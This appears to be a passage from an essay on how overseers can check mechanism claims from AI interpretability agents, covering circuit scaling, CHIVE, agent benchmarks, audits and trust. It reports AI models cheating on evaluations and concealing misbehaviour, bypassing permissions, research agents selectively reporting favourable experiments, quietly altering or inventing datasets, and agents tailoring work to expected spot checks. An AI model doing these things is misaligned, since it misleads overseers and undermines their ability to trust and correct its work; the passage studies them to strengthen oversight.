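| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3 to 6 | 144 |
| Pythia-410M | 11 | 384 |
| Pythia-1B | 3 | 128 |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 256 |
| OLMoE (7 billion, of which it uses 1 billion per token) | 4 | 256 |

The circuit doesn't grow steadily with the number of heads in the model. If this held for other mechanisms, a frontier model's circuits might be small enough to check. But the largest dense model in the table is only about eight times the size of the smallest, and the number of heads counted in the GPT-2 circuit depends on the threshold for including a head.

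*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) covers the IOI task, induction and factual recall at six model sizes, from 160 million to 7 billion parameters. In the Qwen2.5 models, one or two heads dominated each task, and the same head dominated on easy and hard inputs. In the Pythia models, the circuits spread over tens to hundreds of heads, and the most important heads changed with input difficulty.

The paper attributes this to the attention design. Each head in Pythia computes its own keys and values, whereas groups of heads in Qwen2.5 share them. Keys and values are the numbers used to determine which tokens a head attends to and what it copies from them. If this explanation is right, a claim that holds in Pythia could fail in a Qwen model of the same size. But the two families also differ in training data and other design choices, so this comparison can't show that attention is responsible.

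The "tens to hundreds of heads" in Pythia are also hard to reconcile with the three induction heads in the table. The studies probably used different criteria for which heads belong to a circuit. An overseer who compares an agent's circuit with one from a larger model therefore needs both to be found with the same search and threshold.

Of these comparisons, only the Chinchilla study goes beyond 7 billion parameters, and it examined a single model. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) notes that most circuit research has used either models well below a billion parameters or very large ones, and that nobody has systematically compared models from different developers at around a billion. So a trend across small models is weak evidence about a frontier model, especially if the larger model can do the task in ways the small ones can't.

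### How often attribution graphs explain a prompt

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model released in October 2024. They say this share is hard to quantify, and that the cases they published are successes that still capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The researchers judged for themselves which graphs were "satisfying", so the figure of a quarter is not the share of graphs that are correct. Some satisfying graphs may be wrong, and a graph that made no sense to the researchers may have been accurate. The figure is more useful as a warning about selection. An agent with the same success rate that reported ten mechanisms would have tried about 40 prompts. An overseer who checks three of the ten learns nothing about the other 30 prompts, and those may be the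 ones where the model does something unfamiliar. She should ask for the full list of prompts before choosing her sample.

Only Anthropic can repeat the Haiku experiments. Outsiders can use the method on open models, as Hanna and colleagues did when they reproduced the Dallas swap in Gemma-2 2B. Their result is also some evidence that the two-step mechanism exists in models of very different capability, although they used a different transcoder and a strong intervention.

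### Swapping the intermediate step in larger models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) tests the same kind of reasoning in newer models. It mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeats key experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Its method, the Jacobian lens, needs no transcoder. The lens gives each token in the vocabulary a direction in the activations that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later.

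The lens works on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. For layer ℓ, the researchers compute

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream after the last layer at the same or a later position t′. The derivative measures how a small change in h_ℓ,t affects h_final,t′, and E averages it over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual final step for scoring tokens produces a ranked list of words.

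For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the activation's components along "spider" and "ant", so that values of 5 and 1, for example, would become 1 and 5. They left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

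This is a different form of the Dallas swap. The model's own activation sets the size of the change, so the test is less open to the objection that a strong injection can force an answer. Across 50 two-step factual prompts, the swap put the predicted answer first in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The mechanism doesn't seem to disappear in more capable models of this family. The results give little evidence of a trend, since the sampling error is about 13 percentage points either way if each prompt counts once.

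Gurnee and colleagues checked whether the "spider" direction might contain some of the answer "8". If so, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the animal swap took effect about 17% earlier in the layers, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then uses it.

They also tested whether the rest of the activation carried the intermediate step. For 90 prompts, they estimated the direction for the unspoken concept without using the lens, then split it into a part that the lens directions could express and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they held the concept's lens components fixed, swapping the remainder worked in only 6% of trials, so most of its effect had passed through the lens directions in later layers.

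In another experiment, the researchers separated a country from its capital, language and continent by making the same swap, such as France to China, in prompts that asked for each of these. They used 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They mostly failed where the original concept had been only weakly visible through the lens. Such a failure could mean that the model reaches its answer another way, or that the lens has the wrong direction for the concept.

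The route also depended on the task. When the model read a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed which language and which famous author it named. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish, although "Spanish" was visible through the lens there too. An overseer who had tested the mechanism only with questions about the passage would have been wrong about how the model continues it.

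Outsiders can't repeat the Claude experiments, but they can apply the lens to open models. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, did so in his part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. He reports that the core claims held in Qwen 3.6 27B. But on some prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step, so the control for a hidden answer was inconclusive for those prompts. He also suspects that some finer details won't generalise between models.

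Nanda distinguishes methods that find variables from methods that find algorithms, and puts the lens in the first group. It can show that "Texas" is present and affects the answer, but reveals little about how the model computed "Texas" from "Dallas". Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the structure they found scales with model size, and note that smaller models may have a less reliable version or none. So a mechanism found with the lens in a frontier model may not exist in a small one, which matters if an agent proposes to use the small model as a stand-in.

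### What system cards claim

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) discusses the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026). For both models, Anthropic used interpretability tools to investigate questions with no known answer, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so. Anthropic usually hedges these findings in the cards.

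According to one recent card, "the model knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior". Another finding is that a model regarded bypassing permissions as legitimate. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, the second finding is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it believed this was illegitimate. That is a causal claim, and reading the model's activations doesn't test it. Most of the case studies also lack a comparison with what someone would conclude from the transcript alone, so it is unclear how much the tools added. Outsiders can't repeat the readings because they don't have the activations.

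### CHIVE

Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to measure what the tools add where the right answer can be found. It looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and explains it by editing the prompt:

1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots.
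2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags behaviour that seems unexpected and occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response.
3. An Opus agent runs 10 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the fixed question for every one.
4. A model acting as judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation, and the researchers keep only those with high scores.

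In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it described randomNum(10, 2) as returning numbers from 2 to 9, but the code returns 2 to 11. After the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 responses, so the names were causing the error.

The researchers used the measured effects of the edits as the right answers, because the written explanations may be partly wrong. A claim that an edit matters counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. They dropped the cases in between, which probably makes prediction easier than it would be in practice. They also removed claims that were vague, hard to reproduce or based on several changes at once. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

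A second model then predicted whether each claim was true. It received the transcript and a description of the edit. In some conditions, it could also make up to five queries to one of three tools that read the target's activations. The tools were a sparse autoencoder with labelled features, a natural language autoencoder, and an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations).

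The score is the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

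No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a smaller target, Qwen3-8B, and for a model that reasons in text before answering. Neither more queries nor an overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings helped. Removing the filters also made no difference, so the null result doesn't depend on which claims passed them.

### Why the tools did not help

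The tools usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output included a statement that one caused the other for only three of 479 true claims. A judge found at least one weaker clue of a connection for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. In the odds formula, finding a clue would multiply the odds that the edit matters by 0.47/0.30, or about 1.6. But the transcript already contained nearly all of this information, and adding the clues to the predictor's own estimate raised the score by only 0.001.

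The tool did change individual predictions. In one case, Gemma wrongly explained a fragment of code as a trick to stop a compiler from optimising it. The predictor had to judge whether Gemma would make the same error if the fragment appeared alone, and it put the probability at 0.25 based on the transcript. The tool's descriptions mentioned compiler optimisation throughout but never the surrounding context, which suggested a memorised association. The predictor raised its estimate to 0.72, and the error did occur.

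In another case, Gemma filled in the name of a streaming channel, "xqc", that the user had never mentioned, copying it from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The tool's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. An overseer who receives one such description from an agent cannot easily tell which of these cases her own resembles.

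The natural language autoencoder also pushed predictions towards "no effect". Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. The predictor seems to have treated the absence of a stated cause as evidence that there was no cause.

A plausible hypothesis from a tool such as a natural language autoencoder isn't strong evidence that the tool was necessary. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether these tools suggest explanations nobody would have thought of, using four published cases in which an autoencoder had pointed to the cause. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 without mentioning the cause, and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published explanation was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, which may have helped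 the models, and guessing a cause is easier than confirming it.

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how prompt edits would change their own behaviour, then trained each on the same data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. This experiment therefore gives an overseer no reason to trust an agent more when it is explaining a copy of itself.

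### What CHIVE leaves open about a mechanism claim

CHIVE's explanations concern which parts of a prompt cause a behaviour, and a claim about the internal computation could be right or wrong independently of them. For example, "The parameter names mislead Gemma" doesn't specify which features respond to the names or how those features affect the answer. Renaming the parameters would have the same effect under many different circuits.

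The test also excluded patching and steering, because intervening on the model would come close to running the experiment the predictor was supposed to predict. It included no attribution graphs. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations alone may not contain the causal relationship, in which case an overseer would need information from the weights or the circuit. The null result is therefore evidence against relying on an agent's reading of activations, but little evidence against a claim the agent has supported with interventions in the same model.

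The target models were also not frontier models. The behaviours were mostly simple mistakes and odd choices, and a plan to deceive a grader might have a clearer representation. Karvonen and colleagues consider this possible, but think that failure on simple, checkable cases is a bad sign for harder ones. Outsiders can check this result, unlike the Claude results, because the team released the code and data and the target models' weights are public.

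CHIVE's method of editing prompts may be more useful to an outside overseer than the tools it tested, because it needs no access to weights. A full investigation costs about one to two dollars in fees for the investigating model. To test the Dallas claim, the overseer could tell a frontier model to suppose that Dallas is in California, then ask for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model that works out the state first should answer "Sacramento", while one that relies on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin may still say "Austin".

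However, the edit itself might make the model reason through the state, even if it normally uses the memorised link. Two mechanisms can also give the same answers to every prompt, as in He and colleagues' pair of networks. With prompts alone, she can test whether the agent's claim predicts the frontier model's behaviour, but she can't confirm that the model works the way the agent described.

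## What the overseer still takes on the agent's word

After a rerun and a few spot checks, an overseer has direct evidence for part of an agent's mechanism claim. She has to trust the agent for the rest, and that trust has three components:

- Competence: the agent chose tests that could have exposed a false claim, and carried them out correctly.
- Candour: the agent reported its failed tests and discarded attempts as well as its successes.
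- Good faith: the agent did not shape the claim to pass the checks it expected.

An agent that designs good tests doesn't necessarily report all of them. A skilled agent may run excellent tests and report only those that worked, while a careless one may report every test it ran, even though the tests were badly designed.

| Assertion left unverified | Main trust it needs | What the overseer assumes |
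|---|---|---|
| The numbers are as reported | Candour | No omitted run gave a different number |
| The labels are right | Competence | The agent tested each label against its closest rivals |
| The graph shows the model's own computation | Competence | The agent's interventions could have exposed a wrong graph |
| No other pathway matters | Competence and candour | The agent looked for backups and reported any support that remained |
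| The claim holds on other prompts | Candour | The agent reported the wordings on which the mechanism failed |
| The claim holds in larger models | Competence | The agent had good grounds for extending a result it may not have tested there |

If the overseer checked only a sample, every row also depends on the agent's good faith, because she assumes the unchecked parts are about as sound as the checked ones.

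### Competence on circuits with known answers

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, measured agents' competence on 84 small transformers that perform tasks such as counting and sorting. Each was compiled from a program, like the transformer that Miller and colleagues used, but earlier researchers had then retrained it to make its weights look more natural while keeping the circuit the same. The programs therefore give the true role of each of the circuits' 163 components.

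The agent, HYVE, receives a circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs, and must explain what each component does. It observes the component's activity, proposes a role, then writes and runs an intervention to test the proposal. If the result refutes the proposal, HYVE tries again, making at most three attempts in total. If all three fail, it keeps the last proposal as a tentative explanation, so an overseer should ask which of the final explanations passed a test.

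| Model running HYVE | Role correct | Description score | Overall task correct | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The roles come from a list of five, and always choosing the most common one would be right 44% of the time. The description score is more relevant to a mechanism claim, because it measures whether the agent could say what the component does in its particular task. Two language models rated each description as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1), and Khan and colleagues kept the lower rating.

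The agents' hypotheses were usually reasonable, and most failures came in testing them. For 17 components, human raters scored from 0 to 2 how well each hypothesis followed from the observations, and the three stronger models averaged 1.94. The raters also scored whether the planned experiment would really test the hypothesis, giving GPT-5.4 1.71, Gemini 1.41 and Claude 1.24. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but almost half of its attempts to run code failed.

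In one case, the agent proposed that a component detects spam by combining information from earlier words. It planned to patch the component's activations at the positions of spam words, ablate one neuron and see whether performance fell. Performance could fall whether or not the component uses earlier words, so the test could not support that part of the hypothesis. The component actually checks each word separately.

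When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the description scores of the three stronger models fell by only 0.01 to 0.07, so the agent's own validation did little in this system to separate right descriptions from wrong ones. An overseer who reads "validated" in a report should check each clause of the hypothesis against the experiment.

The overseer can't judge an agent's tests by the quality of its answer. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent that used the same Claude model as HYVE but had no prescribed workflow. Claude Code identified the overall task as often as HYVE did, about 77% of the time, but it ran an intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model.

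An agent that describes small circuits well may not do as well on real ones. Khan and colleagues tried HYVE on a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions right, six of GPT-5.4's and only one of Gemini's, although Gemini had the highest description score on the 84 small circuits. Gemini often described a component as a cause of the answer when its activity was only correlated with the answer. This was one circuit, and newer, stronger models may design better tests. The result still suggests that an overseer should want evidence that the agent is competent on circuits like the one in the claim.

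### When the agent already knows the answer

Published circuits in real models seem to offer such evidence. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits, each with 8 to 64 components, that human researchers had already explained. The agent designed its own experiments and made about 14 tool calls per component. Its explanations often agreed with the researchers', though seldom perfectly. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and could not run experiments did about as well.

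Some of this agreement may come from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the attention heads by layer and number and described their roles. During the analysis, it had not said that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms, so an overseer reading the report would have had no sign that the agent already knew the answer.

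Haklay and colleagues then tested whether the agent used its experiments at all, by adding noise to the results it saw:

result shown = (1 − α) × true result + α × scrambled result

If the agent relied only on memory, the noise should have little effect on its accuracy. Accuracy fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so memory can't explain everything. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, which could mean that the agent was drawing on memory or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

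The second explanation is plausible even with a lot of noise. Suppose the true result gives the right name a probability of 0.60 on each of ten prompts, and scrambling moves that probability to a random word each time. With α at 0.7, the random word gets about 0.42 and the right name about 0.18. The right name never comes first, but it is the only candidate that scores well on all ten prompts.

An agent's success on well-known circuits is therefore doubtful evidence of its competence on a new one, which is why Khan and colleagues left the IOI tasks out of their benchmark. Haklay and colleagues suggest a test that needs no published answer. If an agent says that two attention heads do the same job, an experimenter can swap their weights, and the model's output should hardly change. Their score for this test runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads within a group are more interchangeable than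 heads from different groups. For the five circuits they tested, random groups scored −0.18 to −0.28, the experts' groups 0.02 to 0.21, and the agent's groups −0.13 to 0.07 on average. The agent found some real structure, but less than the experts did. The swap test can expose a bad grouping, but it can't show whether the agent has correctly described what a group does.

### Twenty hypotheses and one pass

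Even sound tests can mislead an overseer who sees only some of them. Suppose an agent tests 20 hypotheses about a circuit, all of them false, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

If the agent reports only the hypothesis that passed, the overseer sees one idea and one successful test. A deterministic rerun will reproduce that result without revealing any hypotheses that failed.

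The odds formula shows how much selection weakens the evidence. Suppose a true hypothesis passes with probability 0.80 and a false one with probability 0.05. If the agent fixed a single hypothesis in advance, a pass multiplies its odds by 0.80/0.05, or 16. Now suppose the agent tried 20 hypotheses, of which at most one is true. The probability of at least one pass is 0.92 if one is true and 0.64 if none is, so a reported pass multiplies the odds that one of them is true by only 1.4. Even if one is true, the agent may have reported a different one that passed by luck.

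Retesting on new data can catch most lucky passes, because a false hypothesis has only a 5% chance of passing again. The overseer could also correct for the search by requiring each of the 20 tests to meet a 0.25% threshold, which would bring the overall chance of a lucky pass back to about 5%. But she won't know to do this without a record of the other 19 attempts.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested how two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose which experiment to report. They took five candidate experiments from each system, ranked them from best to worst, and then reversed the order of the test results while leaving the training and validation results unchanged. Both systems systematically favoured experiments with strong test results, even when the other results were weak. Test results no longer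 provide an independent final check once a system uses them to choose what to report.

The systems also made changes to the data that their papers did not mention. In one of 20 runs, Agent Laboratory evaluated its method on only part of the dataset, and in another it made up a synthetic one. However, Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system looked at the test data during training or deliberately chose flattering metrics. The selection bias came from how the systems score their own experiments, so an overseer can receive a report that lacks candour even when the agent did not intend to mislead.

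An agent may also lose track of its own plan. In a case described in *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), The AI Scientist planned to test several ways of splitting the data. A later change to the code left only one, but its paper still described all of them. Rasheed and colleagues attribute such errors to long runs, in which the original plan is no longer prominent in the text the model is working from. An agent that reports testing a mechanism on four templates could be wrong for the same reason.

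### Comparing reports with code and records

One remedy is to accept a research claim only if a record of the work exists. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) does this with two automatic gates. Before the run, the agent must state which files and measurements will show that the run succeeded. Afterwards, a program looks up the run in an experiment log and checks that it finished and that the promised files exist.

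Chen tested this on eight machine-learning tasks. Without gates, the agent claimed success on all eight without recorded evidence for any. Chen counted two unsupported claims with only the later gate and none with both. The additional checks increased the time taken by about 8%.

The agent without gates did not have to keep a log, so some of its claims may have been true but undocumented. Chen says the later gate blocked both unsupported claims, so the earlier gate mainly prevented wasted runs. The study has one author and one run per task, and its tables are inconsistent on whether five or six tasks passed with the later gate alone. More importantly for a mechanism claim, the gates check that evidence exists. A finished run would pass even with a score like the −4.2% that one agent presented as strong support, unless someone had specified an acceptable range in advance.

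In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked whether the code behind agents' reports does what the reports describe. They started with 188 code repositories from one automated research system but could not audit 92 of them, mostly because data or trained models were missing. They found at least one inconsistency between report and code in 28 of the other 96. In ten, the code ran a substantially different method from the one described, and in seven, information from the test data or its labels had leaked into the work.

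Of the 96 repositories, 33 reproduced their reported numbers, but eight of those had an inconsistency. The numbers were reproduced by 25 of the 68 consistent repositories (37%) and eight of the 28 inconsistent ones (29%), so a successful rerun multiplies the odds that the code does what the report describes by roughly 1.3. The true factor is uncertain because the counts are small and some consistent repositories failed only because a file was missing. The repositories were also attempts to improve machine-learning benchmarks, not mechanism claims, but the low factor fits the earlier constructed example of a rerun.

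Shen and colleagues built an auditing agent that both reads and runs the code. It detected inconsistencies in seven of the eight repositories that had reproduced their numbers. Its verdicts on the code and on the reproduction were both correct for 71% of the repositories, compared with 35% for a general coding agent. They note that a fully consistent repository can still contain a badly designed experiment, so even a perfect audit of this kind would not establish competence.

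An auditor does much better with the full record of the work than with the report alone. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an AI research system classified variable stars and reported its findings. The researchers took 50 of its claims, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find the false ones. They measured success by F1, which is 1 if the auditor flags every false claim and no true ones. The auditor scored 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with only the report. The second score is below the 0.67 it would have got by flagging all 50 claims, and is low enough that it must have missed most of the false ones.

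Auditors also did worse on the records of two other research systems, whose organisation made the relevant evidence harder to find. In one test, all three auditors missed that a report had dropped a warning about using the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. The evidence was in the record, but scattered across several experiments. Omissions like this one are likely to be harder for an overseer to catch than altered numbers, which an auditor can look up.

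People had similar difficulty without help. Queen and colleagues gave eight reviewers an hour to find errors inserted into a research paper. The four who had only the paper and the code found an average of 0.25 errors each, while the four who also had the full record and an AI auditor found 3.50. The groups were tiny, and the study can't separate the benefit of the record from that of the auditor. The inserted errors also contradicted the record, whereas an unsound experiment that the agent described accurately would leave no contradiction to find.

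Overseers often lack such a record. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 research systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that code had been released for 83% of them, but random seeds or run records for only 38%. An overseer who runs the agent herself can record everything from the start, but one who receives a finished claim from another organisation has to ask for the record and may not get it.

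### Good faith

A full record shows what the agent did, but an agent can shape its work to pass a check without doing what the check was meant to measure. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as trying to improve a score by exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden strategies, instead of solving the task as intended.

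METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if the model's cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if METR discarded them, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures reliable. It also noted that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges cheating in the model's system card.

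These were software tasks, and METR believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate doesn't carry over to mechanism claims. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. Even so, an overseer checking a mechanism claim can't assume good faith just because the agent is capable.

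METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so visible, since this suggests that OpenAI would notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A clean record is strong evidence of good faith only if an agent lacking good faith would probably have been caught. If an agent can hide its misbehaviour, a clean record's factor in the odds formula is close to 1, so it barely changes the odds.

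The agent's good faith matters most when the overseer generalises from a sample. Suppose a claim contains 20 links, five of which are wrong, and she tests three at random with a perfectly accurate test. The probability that all three are sound is 15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18, or 40%, so she has a 60% chance of finding an error. If the agent knew which three she would test and took care only with those, she would find no errors. The three results would still be correct, but they would give her no information about the other 17 links.

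An agent whose training rewarded it for passing checks could learn, without any deliberate plan, to put its effort where the checks usually fall. An overseer can't tell from a single error whether the agent lacked competence or good faith. Errors from poor competence are likely to turn up in a random sample. If good faith is missing, the remaining errors may be concentrated where she seldom looks, so she should change the kind of check as well as the number.

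### Five confidences in one claim

An overseer can be fairly confident in each part of a claim and still have little reason to believe all of it. Suppose that after her checks on the Dallas claim, she assigns these probabilities:

| Assertion | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The numbers are as reported | 0.98 |
| The labels are right | 0.80 |
| The graph shows the model's own computation | 0.70 |
| No other pathway matters | 0.60 |
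| The claim holds on other prompts | 0.50 |

If the five assertions are independent, the probability that all are true is

0.98 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.16

The assertions probably aren't independent, because the same agent did all the work. An agent that chose its labels carefully is also more likely to have looked for other pathways, which would make the joint probability higher than the 0.16 that independence would give. It could be lower than 0.16 if the assertions tended to fail in different cases. It can't exceed 0.50, because the whole claim can't be more probable than its least probable part.

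The calculation helps her decide what to check next. If further reruns made her certain of the numbers, the product would rise only from 0.165 to 0.168. If tests on new prompts raised the last confidence from 0.50 to 0.90, the product would rise to 0.30. A claim about a frontier model would need a sixth factor, which would lower the product.

### Reducing the trust she needs

The overseer can replace some of this trust with tests and prompts she chooses herself. She should choose them after the agent has submitted its final claim, and draw at least some at random so that the agent can't predict them. For the parts she tests, she then relies on her own competence rather than on the agent's competence, candour or good faith.

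This takes her time and expertise, and interventions require access to the model's weights. It also catches common errors more reliably than rare ones. In the example with 20 links, if five were wrong, testing six at random would find at least one of them 87% of the time. If only one were wrong, six tests would find it 30% of the time. Random testing also doesn't help with questions she never thought to ask, such as whether a backup pathway exists.

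A record of every attempt mainly reduces how much the overseer has to trust the agent's candour. The software that runs the experiments should write the record automatically, so that the agent can't decide what to include. It should cover failed code, refuted hypotheses and abandoned groupings. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping incomplete and failed experiments visible to human reviewers. Chen's earlier gate could also require the agent to state in advance what result would count against each hypothesis, which would let the overseer see whether the agent changed the standard afterwards.

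Reading the record takes more work than creating it. Rasheed and colleagues argue that most of the effort in checking an agent's report goes into tracing each claim to its evidence, and that ordinary logs don't contain those links. A log may list 300 interventions without identifying which of them support the "Texas" label. The overseer can ask the agent to attach the relevant runs to every assertion, including any that count against it, and then search the record for runs the agent left out.

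The overseer can also give the record to an AI auditor, but then she has to trust the auditor. Rasheed and colleagues warn that reviewing agents often work from the same evidence as the agent that wrote the report, so they confirm that the report is consistent and miss earlier errors. False alarms also take time to check. The auditor in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) flagged some scientific code that was labeled correct in the benchmark. In a sample of 20 such flags, some pointed to real differences between the code and its instructions, and others to contradictions in the benchmark. The study did not establish which flags marked real defects.

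Even a complete record doesn't establish that the agent was competent. It can show that the agent tested 20 hypotheses and reported one, but also that it never tested the most important rival explanation. The overseer then has to run the missing test or lower her confidence.

A narrower claim requires less of all three kinds of trust because it contains fewer assertions. If the agent dropped the assertions about other pathways and other prompts from the Dallas claim, the remaining confidences would multiply to 0.98 × 0.80 × 0.70, or 0.55. The claim might then read, "On the prompts tested, the model's answer depends partly on features that represent the state." She could narrow it further and remove most of the doubt about the label by describing the features only by the texts that activate them.

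The narrower claim is less useful to the overseer because it doesn't establish what the model will do with a new wording, or whether disabling the features would stop the behaviour. If the agent chooses how to narrow the claim, it may also drop the assertions that she needed and that would have failed. She should therefore write down what she needs the claim for before she sees the agent's wording, and reject any version that doesn't serve that purpose, even if it is well supported.
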